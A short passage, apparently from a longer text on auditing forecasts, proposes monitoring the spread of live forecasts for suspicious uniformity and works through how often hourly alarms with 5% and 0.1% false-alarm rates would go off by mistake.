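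Another possible check is to monitor the spread of live forecasts. A hundred forecasts in a row between 0.94 and 0.98 would be suspicious if the questions varied, but reasonable if they all concerned routine bills. An alarm that runs every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off by mistake more than once a day, and people would soon ignore it. At 0.1%, it would give a false alarm about once every six weeks.
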